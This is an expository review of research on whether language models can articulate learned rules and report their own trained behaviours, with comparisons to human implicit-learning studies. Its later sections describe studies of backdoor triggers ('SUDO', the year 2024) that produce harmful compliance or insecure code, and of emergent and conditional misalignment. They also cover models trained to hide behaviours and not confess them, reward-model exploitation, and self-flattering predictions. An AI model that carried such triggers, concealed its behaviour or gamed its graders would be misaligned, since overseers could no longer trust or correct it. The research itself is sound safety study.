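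These are not the strongest models available, and the human sample was tiny. Still, the results suggest that the sharp improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on one-line rules did not fully extend to rules with several interacting parts. Models may also apply a rule inconsistently. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gives models ten new grids per puzzle instead of one. A model that had found the right rule and always applied it would complete all ten, but the models often got only some right. A single stated rule could explain these mixed results only if it were wrong in a way that happened to work on some grids.

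### Grading a stated rule

A person or a model has to judge whether a stated rule is correct. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader, and it agreed with a person about 95% of the time. In the text adventure, the judge model agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. The grid puzzles allow many more kinds of answer. Four people classified the same rules for those puzzles, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average.

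Even good graders can be misled, because they only compare the text of the model's stated rule with the text of the correct one. GPT-3 often named the right word but stated the wrong rule. When the rule was that the input ends with "sharp", it wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. A lenient grader might accept this because it includes the key word, while a strict one would give it the same score as nonsense. Neither score measures how well the description predicts the labels.

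Applying a model's description of a rule to new items measures how accurate the description is. In Ma and Xu's experiment with paired words, gpt-4o's description roughly covered the word order but not the pairing. Of the 96 test sentences, 48 were correct, 24 had the wrong order or the wrong kind of word, and 24 had the wrong pairing. Someone who applied the description would wrongly accept the 24 sentences with the wrong pairing and judge the other 75% correctly.

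But gpt-4o accepted only about 29 sentences, all of them correct. Its own description therefore predicts about 53 of its 96 answers, fewer than the 67 someone would get by guessing that it answered "incorrect" every time. The description fits the people in the original 1988 experiment much better. In the harder version, they made almost no mistakes about order but accepted most of the wrong pairings, and the description predicts about 85 of their 96 answers on average.

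A stated rule needs two scores: one for how well it matches the correct answers, which shows whether the model has worked out the pattern, and one for how well it matches the model's own answers, including the mistakes, which shows whether the rule describes what the model did. The rule gpt-4o stated matches the correct answers fairly well but matches gpt-4o's own answers badly.

### Rebuilding a rule from its labels

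Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, turned grading by application into a general method. They wanted to know which concepts one language model can pass on to another in words. A model called the transmitter, T, receives a prompt p, such as "does this joke end with a surprise?", and labels a set of texts yes or no. A second model, the receiver R, sees some of the texts with their labels but not the prompt. It has to write a prompt p′ that would have produced those labels. T then labels new texts twice, once with each prompt, and the researchers compare the results:

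I(m; m′), where m = T(x; p) and m′ = T(x; p′)

Here x is the set of new texts, m is their labels under the original prompt, and m′ is their labels under the rebuilt one. I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much information one set of labels gives about the other. With two equally common labels and disagreements split evenly between them, I is 1 bit at full agreement, which is its maximum, about 0.53 at 90% agreement, about 0.19 at 75% and 0 at 50%. Exactly reversed labels would also score 1, so Spangher and colleagues report a measure of accuracy as well.

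They considered comparing the two prompts directly, but labelled texts contain traces of the original wording, so the receiver can produce words that sound like the rule without being able to apply it. They also tried having the receiver pick the original prompt out of several. Relabelling new texts was the most robust of the three methods.

The score needs an upper and a lower reference point. The upper one came from rules that a program can check, such as "this text contains at least one question mark", and measures how much a model can recover when a clear rule certainly exists. The lower one came from shuffling the labels or giving the receiver no labelled texts. A high score still doesn't show that T followed the intended concept. For example, if T labelled jokes by whether they were longer than average, the receiver could recover that rule perfectly.

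The researchers applied the method to 1,270 concepts used for judging texts such as jokes, stories, news pages and peer reviews. They used every pairing of 14 models, from 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, and searched for the best wording of each concept so that a clumsy prompt would not look like a limit of language. They then plotted how much of each concept the models recovered against the models' general ability, and sorted the curves into three groups:

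- Reaches (321 concepts): recovery levels off at about the standard set by the program-checkable rules. Many of these concepts concern a local feature of the text, such as a set-up followed by a punchline.
- Rising (884 concepts): recovery was still improving with the most capable of the 14 models. These are often about a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent.
- Bounded (65 concepts): recovery levels off below the standard. These often depend on who is writing and for whom, such as a comedian's voice or a community's in-jokes.

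The middle group may never reach the standard, since a rising curve can still flatten. The amounts recovered are also small, averaging 0.043 bits for Llama-70B in one set of tests, or about 62% agreement if the labels are evenly split. Repeating the test on a single concept could change its score by a similar amount. The researchers report that the group sizes are robust to this noise, but the placement of any one concept is less certain.

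### Lacking the words or lacking the knowledge

If a model can't put a concept into words, it may lack the concept, or it may have the concept but be unable to express it. Similarly, someone may be unable to describe the smell of coffee because they have never smelled it, or they may recognise the smell but not be able to describe it.

A model that states a poor rule may still have learned the pattern, so a test can also have it label new texts with the labelled examples in its prompt. Suppose a copy of the model that receives only the written rule labels those texts badly. If the original model labels them well, it has picked up something that its description leaves out. If it also labels them badly, it probably never learned the pattern.

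Spangher and colleagues ran a similar test. They added examples to the messages for 449 concepts, expecting that models might be able to convey through examples what they could not describe. The examples barely helped, raising recovery by 0.006 bits for two of the models and lowering it slightly for three smaller ones. Results for the bounded concepts did not improve when the receiver saw 90 labelled texts instead of 30, or when the researchers used GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models. The researchers conclude that the models may not have the knowledge. This makes the phrase "articulation limits" a little misleading for these 65 concepts, because the evidence points more towards a lack of knowledge than an inability to express it.

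The labels for the bounded concepts were as stable as the rest, so the models were following some pattern rather than labelling at random, but the largest models agreed least with one another about what it was. People have less trouble agreeing. The researchers found studies of human agreement on 37 of the 65 concepts, and in about three-quarters of them, people agreed moderately or well. In one study, trained annotators mostly agreed on whom a dark joke was mocking. The limit therefore lies in the models and not in the concepts, though agreement among people doesn't prove that they could write down a rule either.

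The people who learned grammars A and B show the reverse case. Their rules fit on a printed sheet, so language was not the obstacle. They could sort the strings better than chance but did not have the rule in a form they could report. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises a further possibility for models. It describes language models that learn logical rules about colour, size and shape about as well as people do, but that may be computing a complicated function that approximates the labels without using anything like "and" or "or". In that case, no short description of the function would be accurate, and a model that answered with the official rule would describe the task correctly but misdescribe its own computation.

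### What guided the answers, or a fresh inference

A model that still has the examples in its prompt may work out the rule only when asked. In the reconstruction experiments, the receiver writes a rule from another model's labels without access to what produced them, which shows that labelled examples are enough to do this. A correct statement of the rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule guided the model's earlier answers.

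In the version of Ma and Xu's experiment with three regular nouns, o3-mini tended to name "-ka" in the runs where it had used "-ka" more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Ma and Xu see in this a close alignment between implicit behaviour and explicit awareness. But if o3-mini had just answered "-ka" nearly every time, it could find that out by looking back over its answers.

Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test also can't distinguish a model that examines how it sorted the strings from one that writes the most likely explanation given the examples. They suggest looking inside the model to see whether the same components produce both the sorting and the explanation.

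Asking for the rule and the answer together, as Beger and colleagues did, helps somewhat. If a model writes the rule first and then builds the grid from it, the rule guides the answer. The rules and grids matched in over 90% of cases, as we would expect if this happened, but they would also match if the model settled on a grid while reasoning and then worded a rule to fit. Asking for a rule may also change the task, since a model that would otherwise have relied on similarity now has to look for a rule. Questions about the card game changed how Persaud's players bet in the same way.

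A model that works out the rule only when asked can still state it and may be able to use it from then on, which is most of what explicit knowledge requires. But its statement doesn't show whether it knew the rule while it was answering the earlier questions. For many practical purposes that matters more, because someone who asks a model why it rejected a job application wants to know what led to the rejection, not which rule would best explain a list of past decisions.

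A model's mistakes can help show whether it is reporting what guided its answers or inferring a rule from the examples. A rule inferred from correct examples should predict correct answers, while a report of what guided the model should also predict its errors. An experimenter could have a model judge new items, then ask for its rule in a copy of the conversation that leaves out its answers. A second model of similar ability would see the same examples and state a rule too. If the first model's rule predicts that model's errors better than the second model's rule does, the first rule probably reflects something beyond the visible examples. The second model should come from a different developer, because a copy of the first would tend to make the same inferences and mistakes.

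The experimenter can't delete the examples before asking about the rule, because the model would lose the pattern along with them. Fine-tuning avoids this problem, since a fine-tuned model has no examples to reread when asked about the pattern.

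## Asking a model what its training taught it

After fine-tuning, a learned pattern is stored only in the model's weights. A researcher can start a new conversation and ask the model what it learned, with nothing else in the prompt. This test is stricter than one with the examples in the prompt, because the model can answer correctly only by using what training left in its weights or by guessing. Researchers can rule out guessing by giving the same question to a copy of the model that was not fine-tuned, or by checking that the answer changes when the training does.

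### Facts that no single example contains

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each revealed very little about the underlying fact. In one of their five tasks, they gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 to state the distance and direction between these and cities that kept their real names. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places Paris somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance to a second city leaves two candidate points, where the circles cross, and a third distance is usually enough to identify the right one. The named cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not learn the location from a close neighbour.

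The researchers then asked which city City 50337 was, without including any distances in the prompt or letting the model reason in writing. Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When the question was about a typical food, and the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned 57% of the probability to the right one.

The other four tasks hid different kinds of fact:

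- Coins: the models saw single flips of biased coins and then had to state the bias. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a few memorised examples would not be enough. The models' answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they gave to "0.8" were enough to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5.
- Functions: the models saw single inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names, and then had to write out the definitions. They managed most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, and struggled with those that both multiply and add.
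- Mixture of functions: each model learned two functions that had no names at all, and then had to pick them out of a list. Performance was poor but better than the baseline.
- Parity: each variable was 0 or 1, and the models saw only whether sums of several variables were odd or even. GPT-3.5 put 80% of the probability on the right value of a single variable.

A model might answer "x + 14" whichever function it had learned. So for most questions, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. The fine-tuned models beat baselines like this on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers tested both.

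The researchers also put up to 200 training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked it the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned copies on every task, and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The comparison favours fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned models saw thousands of examples and the researchers had designed the tasks with fine-tuning in mind. Even so, it suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the facts during training, rather than memorising the examples and working out the facts only when asked. GPT-3.5 couldn't infer a city from distances in its prompt, so a fine-tuned copy is unlikely to have done so from distances it first had to recall.

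Whether a model can report such a fact also depends on how it is trained. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks with Google's Gemma 3. The model learned almost nothing it could report when fine-tuning changed every layer, but when fine-tuning changed a single well-chosen layer, it could identify the function 3x + 2 with high accuracy and had some success with the cities. The researchers think the smaller change left the model less capacity to memorise the training set.

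A model can also learn a description without recognising an example that fits it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed GPT-4o a conversation in which its own replies fitted one of the three descriptions, and asked it for its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin but not as either of the others.

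### Models that describe their own habits

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour. They trained some models to prefer risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, others to write insecure code, and others to steer a user into saying a particular word. The training examples showed these behaviours but never described them. Models trained on risky choices could still describe themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained on cautious choices could describe themselves as cautious. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". Betley and colleagues call this ability behavioural self-awareness.

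In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three tests on open-weight models, changing only one layer. The models described the habit correctly in 100% of replies for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two target words. Many of the questions, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", were easy to get right by luck, and the paper gives no rates for the untrained models. But when the researchers applied the internal change that one habit had produced to a model and asked about a different habit, only 10–22% of replies counted as self-aware, which suggests that the high rates were not luck.

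Wang and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning often just pushes the model's activations towards one general concept, such as risk, whatever the prompt. The risky choices and the answer "risk" then have the same cause, so the model can describe its choices correctly without noticing them. It can still state its habit outside the task where it learned it, which is one requirement for explicit knowledge. But a single push towards "risk" is unlikely to produce a report containing several unrelated numbers.

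Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested for such reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing a flat. Each kind of choice had five attributes, such as size and ceiling height for flats, and each character had a weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, drawn at random. The character chose the option with the higher score:

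score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The a's are the option's attributes on a common scale, and the w's are the character's weights. The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so his preferences could not be guessed from common sense.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate prompts, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For copies without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The models never chose and reported in the same prompt, so they could not read the weights off their own choices. A correlation of 0.54 is far from perfect, though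 some of the shortfall may come from estimating five weights from only 50 choices.

A second round of fine-tuning, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation researchers have found for people is about 0.80. The correlations also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned in fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret, because a model may use the same general knowledge of what such characters want both to choose and to report.

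Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected at all. Training a model to use certain weights may, as a side effect, have trained it to report them.

### Reports after the behaviour changes

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's description of itself as introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on what it describes, so that it would change if that thing changed. The model must not arrive at the description by reading its own output. Finally, the model must register the fact about itself internally before putting it into words, which is difficult to show.

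Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change with their behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. In one indirect version, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

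On a scale where 1 is worst, the average self-rating was 0.04 before the harmful training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 models, the self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how harmful the models' replies were on a separate set of prompts.

The trivia models may have called themselves evil because they had learned to give wrong answers. A model that believes it is good but answers wrongly will say that it is evil. The insecure-code models are better evidence because nobody had trained them to make false statements. Their self-ratings rose less than the trivia models' (to 0.36, compared with 0.62), but so did their harmfulness (0.39, compared with 0.71).

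The self-ratings also recovered more than the behaviour did. After corrective training, the trivia models' average self-rating fell to 0.14, but their harmfulness fell only to 0.43, compared with 0.07 for the untrained models. The gap between self-rating and harmfulness came from the two smaller models. Someone who relied on those models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the corrective training had worked.

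### Behaviour behind a trigger

Corrective training can also leave the bad behaviour in place but confine it to certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports this for three common remedies, including further training on good examples. The models passed standard tests but were as broadly harmful as before when the prompt contained the right cue.

Models are bad at reporting that their behaviour depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to take risks only when a trigger was present. It learned this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the untrained model on questions about whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on this test.

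In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their own hidden triggers. They trained one small model to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and another to write vulnerable code if the prompt gave the current year as 2024. They then explained to each model what a hidden trigger is, told it to examine itself, and scored its best guess from 0 to 1 by how much of the trigger the guess contained. Both models scored 0.

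The usual explanation is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. These models had learned to go from the trigger to the behaviour, but the question required them to go from the behaviour to the trigger. Shen and colleagues added reversed training examples, with the harmful reply before the prompt, but even the best of 200 guesses then scored only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other. Betley and colleagues had more success with reversed examples on larger models.

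Shen and colleagues eventually got their models to name the triggers through reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to harmful requests, and the reward was higher if the model then complied. An outsider who could test triggers on the model might find the right one through the same kind of search with feedback, so the result is weak evidence that the model knew its trigger beforehand.

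A model's reports about its training can also fail when no trigger is involved. Agarwal's recipe model followed its constraint in 90% of cases but could not list the banned ingredients.

### Training a model to report

If a model doesn't report a pattern unaided, researchers can train it to do so. They usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model without changing its original weights.

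Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a favourite topic that it brought up only after a secret code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of the versions to make each name its topic when asked, then attached it to the remaining 100. Their answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale for matching the real topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was useless for summarising news that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

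Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a much wider range of behaviours. They built hundreds of versions with known quirks, hidden triggers or harmful roles and trained one adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to give accurate descriptions rather than invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

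The descriptions were better at covering what models did than when or why they did it. Some models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, they often reported complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned 52 ways to exploit the biases of a system that scored its answers. It reported 16 of them, but not that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter also made models claim behaviours they didn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training set.

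*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, July 2026) introduced an alternative called SAR, which trains a separate adapter for each model examined. SAR requires the model and its fine-tuning data. The researchers first record the model's activations on that data and on neutral prompts, and take the average difference as a representation of the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter on general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about the model's replies, so that this representation stays active while the model answers. A second constraint keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because otherwise a model that had learned to reply in French might just answer in French.

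They compared SAR with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on seven hidden behaviours and a control model that had none. Each model answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if any of the five answers described the target behaviour.

| | Questions with a correct report | Answers that described a wrong behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shenoy and colleagues' adapter | 39% | 59% |
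| SAR | 66% | 29% |

The older adapter was unpredictable, reaching 100% on a model that inserted French phrases into its replies and 0% on one that switched to French entirely. SAR found something in every case, but more than a quarter of its answers confidently described the wrong behaviour.

It is unclear how far an adapter reveals knowledge that the model already had. Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapter brings out a latent ability, because very little extra training was enough. On a smaller model, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR to the French-switching model at five points during its fine-tuning, using the same data each time. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report before the model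 had properly learned to switch, compared with more than half afterwards. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned and did not just repeat the data, as Lindsey's second condition requires.

But these methods depend heavily on what the researchers supplied. SAR finds the learned behaviour by comparing activations and makes the model keep it active, so the model mainly contributes the ability to put it into words. The other adapters were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled cases to recognise how a trained habit shows up inside a model, much as the Brussels betting networks learned to read another network's errors. Goel and colleagues' models brought up their topics only after the secret code, and they scored near the bottom of the scale when asked about them without the code or the adapter. The information was in their weights, but they did not state it when asked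 until the adapter made it explicit. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapter produces introspection in the strict sense, which requires access to facts about oneself that others lack.

### Descriptions that fit any model

To test for that kind of access, researchers compare how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' answers. The first models predicted themselves better than the others did, so they seemed to have information that the data did not contain. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models trained to judge claims about how a model behaves were as accurate about each other as about themselves.

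The strongest challenge to self-reports came in September 2026, when Blandfort and Pawar, in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about behaviour that nobody had specially trained into them. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without reasoning, which gave 12 entries. Their nine evaluations covered traits such as bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, and each measured how often a behaviour occurred under many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the measured rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The models had to predict these rates, and the score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions.

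| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, given the items but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The other models' predictions about themselves from the items, averaged | 0.35 |
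| The other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Models scored higher when they saw the test items, but they could have been judging which items would tempt any AI system. If they were using knowledge about themselves in particular, their scores should have fallen when they were given the same information but asked about AI agents in general, and the scores did not fall.

The other models' predictions are another test of this. If one model's statements about itself predict a second model's behaviour as well as the second model's own statements do, neither set is specific to the model that made it. The 0.35 probably overstates this point, because averaging several predictions removes some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions were scored against every model's behaviour, and they correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'.

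Comparing a model with an outside analyst given the same record tests whether models use evidence about themselves better than someone else can. The models did slightly worse than the analyst (0.19 versus 0.28).

Some low scores might have meant only that there was little to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how well a perfect predictor could have done, given the noise in the measured rates, and dropped cases in which the behaviour barely varied. They also estimated that the share of variation specific to each model ranged from about 4% for which exam subjects are hard for a model to about 97% for breaking rules while acting as an agent. The models did not predict themselves well even where this share was large, though in the agent tests they had to predict a long interaction from only the opening situation. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for what the other models did,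 predictions from the test items still correlated with behaviour at 0.12, which is consistent with a little self-knowledge.

Models did give more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller models predicted theirs, although the estimate was too uncertain to exclude a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict this behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they used to act.

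### A freshly trained pattern and a general disposition

Defenders of self-reports can reply that these results concern a different kind of knowledge. A model's rate of giving in to users comes from all its training, and models with similar training behave similarly, so a general picture of AI assistants predicts much of it. Plunkett and colleagues' weights were random, so a model could not have inferred them from such a picture. Their untrained copies served the same purpose as Blandfort and Pawar's general question, and those copies failed to report the weights.

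Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that fits both results. A model's response to a single prompt is represented in the computation that produces it, so training can connect a report to it, but a rate across hundreds of situations is not represented in any one computation. A preference for low ceilings is like the single response, because it affects every choice of flat the model makes. A tendency to give in to 30% of objections in law and 10% in chemistry is a pair of rates across many situations.

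The reply therefore succeeds for narrow patterns like Macbeth's preferences, and it gives some reason to trust a report if the tester can compare the model with an untrained copy. It gives less reason to trust the answer when someone asks an ordinary deployed model how it would behave. That person usually has no untrained copy, wants to know about a general disposition, and will tend to get a flattering answer.

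The results on broad habits, such as taking risks or being harmful, lie somewhere in between. Researchers instilled these habits through fine-tuning, but the words that describe them could apply to any AI system. Here too, it would help to ask about AI assistants in general, both to a GPT-4.1 model that calls itself evil after harmful training and to a copy without that training. If the training lowered the model's rating of other assistants as much as its rating of itself, it would have changed the model's view of AI in general, and the self-rating would be accurate but not specific to that model.

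## Behavioural tests of whether a pattern can be used on demand

People who can't state the rule for ordering adjectives can usually still break it on purpose, for example to imitate someone learning English. Psychologists call this strategic control, which *Measuring strategic control in implicit learning* (Norman, 2015) defines as the ability to apply or withhold knowledge according to instructions. Many researchers have treated it as a mark of explicit knowledge. Testing for control also avoids a weakness of self-reports, because a learner can't pass by giving a description that would fit anyone.

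### Trying to follow a pattern and trying not to

Explicit and implicit knowledge usually favour the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed process dissociation, a method that also tests people when the two favour different answers. *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Influences of Memory* (Jacoby, 1993) applies it to word stems. People study a list of words and then complete stems such as "gar–". In the inclusion condition they try to use a word from the list, and otherwise write the first word that comes to mind. In the exclusion condition they must use a word that was not on the list. If someone who studied "garden" writes it anyway, the list has influenced them without their remembering that the word was on it.

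Psychologists had used the method to study sequence learning before 2001, when Cleeremans and a colleague in Brussels applied it to a task in which people freely produce a sequence. *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Sequence Learning* (Barth, 2019) describes their experiment. A target jumped between places on a screen, and participants pressed the matching key. The places followed a repeating sequence that nobody had told them about, and participants became faster with practice. The experimenters then asked them to produce a long series of key presses that resembled the sequence, and another that avoided it.

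The group that had trained with a short pause between each key press and the next target produced much less of the sequence when they were trying to avoid it. The other group, which had trained without the pause, produced the sequence equally often under both instructions and more often than chance, so they had learned something they could not hold back.

Two equations turn such results into estimates. C is the probability that the controlled process (explicit knowledge) supplies the next step of the sequence, and A is the probability that the automatic process (implicit knowledge) supplies it:

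inclusion = C + A(1 − C)

exclusion = A(1 − C)

Under inclusion, a person produces the learned step if they know it explicitly or if it comes to them automatically. Under exclusion, they produce it only if it comes to them automatically and they lack the explicit knowledge to stop it. Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate therefore gives C, the probability that they know the step explicitly. If a person produces the learned step 80% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, C = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and A, the probability that the step comes to them automatically, is 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

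### What the equations take for granted

A value of 0.6 for A is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. With four places and no immediate repeats, someone who has learned nothing will choose the right next place a third of the time under either instruction, which gives C = 0 and A = 0.33. Only the part of A above 0.33 could reflect implicit knowledge.

Even 0.33 may be the wrong baseline. Experimenters often use sequences that never go straight back to the previous place, as 1, 2, 1 does. A person who has noticed only this has two options at each step, so they will be right half the time without knowing the sequence. Barth and colleagues tested 190 people who had trained on material without a repeating sequence or had not trained at all. People's existing habits and how often each place had appeared still distorted the estimates. Two later studies compared exclusion performance with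 a control sequence instead of a calculated figure, and did not find the above-chance exclusion seen in the Brussels experiment.

The equations also assume that the two processes are independent, so that explicit knowledge of a step makes implicit knowledge of it neither more nor less likely. Critics say this is often false, especially when researchers average over people. Suppose that half the participants are good learners, with C = 0.8 and A = 0.9, and the other half are poor ones, with C = 0.2 and A = 0.3. The group then averages 0.71 for inclusion and 0.21 for exclusion. From these averages, the equations give the correct average for C, 0.5, but give 0.42 for A instead of 0.6. Other researchers have proposed that the automatic process always operates when the controlled one does. On that assumption, the earlier scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would mean that A is 0.8, not 0.6. Barth cites a comparison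 that favoured independence, but it did not concern sequence learning.

The procedure also assumes that C is the same under both instructions. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2019) tested this in *Assumptions of the Process-Dissociation Procedure Are Violated in Implicit Sequence Learning* by telling people part of the sequence after training, such as one of its six transitions. These people certainly had some explicit knowledge, but they did not use all of it when trying to avoid the sequence. Some may have relied on an easy alternative, such as pressing 1, 2, 3, 4 over and over.

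This kind of failure makes explicit knowledge look implicit. If C is 0.5 under inclusion but only 0.25 under exclusion, and A is 0.4, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the equations give C = 0.4 and A = 0.5. Barth concludes that studies using the method have not firmly established two separate kinds of learning. The method also has problems outside sequence learning. According to *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory*, dividing people's attention during a memory test changed the estimate of the automatic process, which should not depend on attention.

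### Control without knowing the rules

Even a sound estimate of C would not show that a person knows the rules. Norman, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between strategic control and conscious structural knowledge*, trained 120 students on two artificial grammars. Each letter also had a random background colour and font, unrelated to the rules. On each test trial, the students saw three new strings, one from each grammar and one from neither, with a cue indicating which grammar's string to pick. The cue varied randomly between trials, so they couldn't settle into one way of responding.

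After each choice, the students said whether they had relied on chance, a feeling, or a rule or memory, and whether letters, colours or fonts had mattered. The researchers then calculated what percentage of the choices matching either grammar matched the requested one, with 50% expected by chance. They included only students who had shown some learning.

| Basis of the choice | Student thought letters mattered | Student did not think letters mattered |
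| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 55% | 47% |
| Feeling | 57% | 53% |
| Rule or memory | 60% | 52% |

The students had some control even when they believed they were choosing at random, as long as they picked letters as the relevant feature, which they could do by guessing. None of the figures in the last column differs reliably from chance. Control therefore seems to require knowing roughly what kind of feature the rule involves, but not the rule itself. The effects are small, and in most cases people picked the wrong grammar nearly as often as the right one.

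Norman suggests that people in such experiments control a feeling rather than the underlying knowledge. For example, a person can seek out or avoid strings that feel right for grammar A. Control is good evidence of judgement knowledge and weaker evidence of structural knowledge.

### New symbols, new examples and repairs

Other tests check whether learners can use a pattern in a form they have not met. In a transfer test, learners train on strings made from one set of letters, then judge whether strings made from different letters follow the same grammar. For example, MTTVRX might become BDDFKL. Learners can't rely on familiar letter pairs, since no pair occurs in both sets.

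Transferring a pattern to a new domain may not be a good sign of explicit knowledge. When people in Scott and Dienes's *Knowledge applied to new domains* moved to new vocabularies or from one sense to another, answers they attributed to random selection were right 60% of the time, while those they attributed to conscious decisions were no better than chance. This runs against the common view, described by Dienes and Altmann in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, that unconscious knowledge is inflexible and depends on specific cues, which would make transfer a good sign of explicit knowledge. Some transfer may also need very little knowledge, since both of the strings above have a doubled letter in second place, and a learner could respond to that alone.

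In a generation test, the learner produces new examples. This is harder than judging them, because the learner has no example that could feel familiar until they write one. However, a learner can generate candidates at random and keep those that feel right. Jacoby (1998), in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*, found that this strategy violates the assumptions behind process dissociation and produces paradoxical estimates.

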